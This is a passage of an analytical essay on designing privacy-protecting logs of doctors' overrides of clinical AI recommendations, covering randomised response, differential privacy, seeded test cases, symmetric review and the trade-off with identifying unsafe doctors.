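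Comments are particularly likely to reveal who wrote them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that identified pseudonymous Hacker News users from their profiles and conversations with high precision, matching what would take a human investigator hours. A colleague who knows how the doctor writes may recognize the doctor's comments without any AI.

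The custodian could have a language model rewrite each comment as a plain statement of the fault, such as "the chart lacked a penicillin allergy". This would lose the angry wording that helped researchers find broken alerts in Boston, so the custodian should record the tone in a separate field.

Pooling entries from many hospitals hides individuals better. If 50 hospitals each contribute a team of eight, an entry could come from any of 400 people, and developers can't easily tell which hospital it came from. But they lose the information about local rules that they need to recognize protocol overrides. For local use, the custodian could report only totals, as Kawakami and colleagues did with the demographics of the hotline workers they interviewed. Even totals can expose people, because a report that all eight doctors overrode an alert reveals what each of them did.

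### Randomised response

A hospital can also hide individual answers by adding errors on purpose. Suppose it asks doctors each month whether they accepted a recommendation that they thought they should override. Before an answer leaves the doctor's computer, the software keeps it with probability 0.75 and reverses it otherwise. If $\pi$ is the true share of "yes" answers and the hospital receives 40% "yes", then

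$$0.40 = 0.75\pi + 0.25(1-\pi), \qquad \pi = 0.30.$$

The hospital learns that about 30% of doctors held back, but it can't be sure whether any particular doctor did. If a doctor's recorded answer is "yes", there is a 56% chance that the doctor actually said yes.

This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 400 doctors, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, compared with 4.5 if the software passed on every answer unchanged. The hospital would need about 4.6 times as many answers to get the same precision.

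The protection also wears off when the same person answers repeatedly. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the standard formula for the probability of passing on the true answer,

$$P(\text{true answer}) = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1},$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. A probability of 0.75 corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.1, which means that a recorded "yes" is three times as likely from someone who said "yes" as from someone who said "no". After a year, a doctor who said "yes" every month would have about nine recorded "yes" answers and three "no" answers. That pattern is 729 times as likely from someone who always said "yes" as from someone who always said "no".

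To protect all twelve answers together as much as it protects a single answer, the software would have to divide $\varepsilon$ by twelve. It would then pass on the true answer only 52% of the time, and the hospital would need more than 120 times as many answers to get the same precision.

This makes the method a poor fit for training on overrides. Developers could reverse some preference pairs, so that the data sometimes ranked amoxicillin above doxycycline when the doctor had chosen doxycycline. But Singh and colleagues expect each clinician to give 10,000 to 15,000 responses in six months. To protect 10,000 responses together, developers could keep the true preference only 50.003% of the time, which is almost the same as choosing at random. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that the guaranteed limit on the trained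 model's error gets worse as each person supplies more preferences, though more data should normally help.

They propose averaging each person's influence on the model and adding noise during training, which worked better than the other methods they tested. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) applies the privacy protection only when training the model that scores the options, then builds the final system from those scores. Both approaches make it hard to recover one person's choices from the finished model, but they don't replace the custodian, because somebody still has to hold the real answers. Randomized response is more useful for occasional surveys about sensitive behavior, including whether doctors are holding back overrides.

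### Weighting by skill without names

Developers who want to give skilled clinicians' overrides more weight have to know which entries came from the same person, but not who that person is. The competence score that Singh and colleagues propose needs only a stable code and a clinical field, such as heart failure, to compare a clinician's responses over time.

Their starting estimates also use credentials and experience, which could identify someone in a small team. The custodian could supply broad bands instead, such as "specialist, more than ten years". Or the custodian could calculate the weights and send developers each entry with a weight but no code. It would have to round the weights to a few levels, since a weight as precise as 0.83714 would distinguish one expert's entries just as a code does.

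A permanent code also becomes easier to trace as entries accumulate. Issuing new codes every year would reduce this risk, but the developers would have to estimate everyone's skill again. A large hospital would probably have enough data to do that, but a small clinic might not.

The score is most helpful for giving an inexperienced clinician extra guidance on doses and tests, which requires linking it to that clinician. The software could look up the clinician's code at login and show the guidance without telling a manager.

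### Recording the expert's view first

Override logs don't include doubts that experts don't act on. Software can record a disagreement without an override by asking the doctor to choose a treatment before it shows its recommendation. For example, the doctor might enter doxycycline and then accept the software's recommendation of amoxicillin. Researchers often use this sequence of first judgment, advice and final decision, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls a classic framework.

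When the answers are numbers, recording them before and after the advice shows how far it moved someone. If a doctor first chooses 20 milligrams, the software recommends 40 and the doctor settles on 30, the doctor gave the advice a weight of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found an average weight of 0.51 in a pathology experiment, and people seemed to give the AI more weight under time pressure.

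Recording experts' first views is more useful when they often change their minds. In the eardrum study, an override log would have contained only about a fifth of the clinicians' initial disagreements with the AI.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found nearly the opposite. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight gave their own answers first. After seeing the AI's answers, those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers and kept about 95% of the ones that disagreed with the AI, so an override log would have missed very few of their disagreements.

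Asking experts for their own view before showing them the AI's may also change their final decision. When the AI reported a finding, radiologists who had answered first agreed with it 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the others. On the findings where the correct answer was most reliably known, those who answered first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% versus 62%) and less often when it was right (94% versus 96%). These accuracy differences could be due to chance, but they are what we would expect if answering first made radiologists more willing to override the AI. A hospital that asked for experts' own views first in every case might therefore see more overrides, including mistaken ones.

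The effect isn't consistent across settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that measures such as making people commit to an answer first reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites an experiment in which three measures meant to interrupt automatic acceptance didn't reduce bias among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Answering first added almost no time in the X-ray study, with averages of 191 and 189 seconds per image. But individual radiologists' averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

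Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult a customized GPT-4 before or after forming their own view of difficult cases. Doctors who gave their own view first took 688 seconds per case and the others took 631, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant. Overall scores were similar, but doctors who saw the AI's view first scored about 9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

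The transcripts also suggested that the doctors' answers influenced the AI, even though the researchers had told it to analyze each case independently before considering them. A hospital should therefore have the software generate and store its recommendation before it receives the doctor's view.

Delaying advice is a bad idea in an emergency. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports that in 103 of 306 decisions in simulated time-critical cases, participants had answered and moved on before a correct recommendation appeared.

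It makes more sense to ask for a first view in a random 5% of non-urgent cases. For a clinician with 500 recommendations a week, that would be 25 cases and about 24 extra minutes, if each took 57 seconds longer. Warnings that appear in response to a drug order need no extra question, because the order already shows the clinician's first view.

### Reviewing acceptances and overrides alike

Under symmetric review, experts can't avoid questions by accepting everything. In the threshold model, the burden $m$ now applies to both choices. With $q$ again the probability that the recommendation is wrong, and $A$ and $B$ the expert's costs from a missed error and a mistaken override, the expert overrides when

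$$qA + m > (1-q)B + m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q > \frac{B}{A+B}.$$

The burden cancels out. In the earlier example, where questions about overrides alone raised the threshold to 65%, it would return to 50%.

In the numerical example, a hospital that reviewed 5% of overrides and 5% of acceptances would check about 53 overrides and 448 acceptances. Earlier, reviewers estimated the AI's error rate by checking all 1,050 overrides and 500 of the acceptances. The earlier method gives developers more information, but it makes overrides about 18 times as likely as acceptances to be checked.

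The hospital can avoid this conflict because the burden on experts comes mostly from answering questions. Reviewers can study every override in coded form without contacting anyone, and question experts about only a random 5% of all decisions.

The cancellation works only if overriding and accepting are equally burdensome. If the software requires a reason for every override and none for an acceptance, overriding is more trouble. It should ask for a one-click reason equally often in both cases, or make the reason optional. Hiding the expert's choice from reviewers would also keep them from judging overrides more harshly than acceptances.

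Symmetric review can still change the threshold through $A$ and $B$. If reviewers can prove a missed error more easily than a mistaken override, experts will worry more about missed errors and override more. Review may also make experts more careful. In experiments from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying people for correct answers made them more accurate and more likely to override AI advice. Pay differs from review by colleagues, but both give people a reason to check advice before accepting it.

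### Telling experts what changed

Allegheny County's hotline workers stopped giving feedback partly because the replies explained why the score had been right. In a hospital, a better reply would be "Eleven people reported penicillin allergies missing from charts. From Monday, the software will include a question about them." Grouping the reports also avoids identifying anyone. When developers decide to keep a recommendation that many experts dislike, they should explain why and invite evidence that they are wrong.

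One visible change may not be enough to convince experts that their feedback matters. In week nine of their study, Faas and colleagues used the tutors' feedback to rewrite the AI's instructions, mainly to make its explanations shorter and its hints less revealing. The tutors became clearer about the purpose of their work, but they still doubted that their feedback mattered. One had noticed the change in the AI, but others complained that they couldn't regularly see improvements. Some also disagreed about how the AI was supposed to behave, which made it hard to know what feedback to give.

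The custodian should therefore reply often and link its replies to particular reports. The codes can carry both these replies and developers' follow-up questions. This would take staff time, but it is less wasteful than collecting thousands of comments that doctors have stopped taking seriously.

### Testing for a chilling effect

These safeguards might not work, so the hospital should test them. It could introduce the new logging in a few departments at a time, in random order, and give every department the same kinds of seeded cases throughout. During the rollout, some departments would have the new logging while others waited for it.

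This is better than comparing one department before and after managers start reading overrides, because experts' behavior changes anyway. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) studied an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. If managers had started reading overrides during that time, an analyst comparing rates before and after could have wrongly attributed the whole fall to that change.

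For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in the share of seeded errors that experts override, the hospital needs about 97 independent responses with the new logging and 97 without it. (The earlier figure of 95 comes from a slightly simpler formula.) Several responses from one doctor count for less. If each doctor gives $k$ responses and the correlation between two responses from the same doctor is $\rho$, the hospital has to multiply the number of responses by

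$$1 + (k-1)\rho.$$

| Seeded errors per doctor | Doctors per group if $\rho = 0.1$ | Doctors per group if $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 97 |
| 5 | 28 | 43 |
| 10 | 19 | 36 |
| 20 | 15 | 33 |

Going from ten seeded errors per doctor to twenty only slightly reduces the number of doctors needed, and it doubles the work for each of them. These figures are optimistic, since doctors in the same department influence one another and the hospital has to allow for changes over time. With only three departments, there are six possible orders for introducing the new logging, so even a perfect match between its introduction and a fall in overrides would happen by chance one time in six. With six departments, there are 720 possible orders.

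The test can't measure the effect of recording itself, because the hospital also has to record responses to seeded cases in the waiting departments, and the law may require an operational log everywhere. It measures what happens when experts learn that more people will read their overrides, or will use them differently. If doctors already assume that managers read everything, the test could find no difference even though all of them are holding back.

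Secret monitoring might capture more natural behavior, but it would destroy trust if staff found out. It would be fairer to ask doctors to agree in advance to occasional seeded cases, without telling them when the cases will appear, and to give individual results only to the custodian. The hospital could also use patients' charts to review decisions made before it announced the new system. The randomised survey, which asks doctors about recommendations they wished they had overridden, would provide a separate check.

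### The case for identifiable records

The main objection to this design is that it could protect dangerous doctors. In Goldsmith-Pinkham's study of more than 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists, some radiologists rejected half of the embolisms the AI reported, while others accepted nearly all. Unless these radiologists saw very different patients, some were probably making many mistakes. A patient with an untreated clot could die, and the family would reasonably ask why the hospital had chosen not to find out who was responsible.

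The custodian can look for such patterns by code rather than by name. If one code has an unusual override rate, independent reviewers can check a random sample of that doctor's acceptances and overrides. If the sample looks worrying, the custodian can contact the doctor privately and offer training. Confidentiality should have one further exception, for a doctor who refuses training after reviewers find a pattern that endangers patients. Aviation's safety programs similarly withdraw protection from pilots who don't complete their retraining.

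Reviewers would need more than a handful of cases. Experts in the numerical example make the wrong decision 8.5% of the time. If reviewers check 20 decisions by an average expert, the chance that at least four are wrong is about 8%. Among 400 equally skilled experts, about 34 would do this badly by chance.

Outcomes can also be misleading evidence of whether an override was correct. After radiologists diagnosed an embolism that the AI had not reported, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no embolism in 54% of later scans done within 30 days. Many of those overrides may have been mistaken, but treatment could also have dissolved some of the clots, and the figure covers only patients who had another scan.

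Under this design, hospitals keep their legal duties and doctors get no immunity. The operational log and the patient's chart still include names, so the hospital can investigate as it does now if a patient complains, a colleague raises a concern or somebody is injured. It only gives up the ability to search everyone's overrides for people to discipline.

Without named monitoring, some incompetent doctors would probably keep working for longer. But named monitoring can also do harm by discouraging good overrides. In the earlier example of a chilling effect, total harm rose by 530 units per 10,000 recommendations. Suppose one expert in twenty overrides half of the right recommendations they see, when the normal share is 5%. Finding and correcting all of these experts would prevent about 200 mistaken overrides, or 200 units of harm, so named monitoring would do more harm than good. If the test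 found no chilling effect, named monitoring would be worthwhile by the same calculation.
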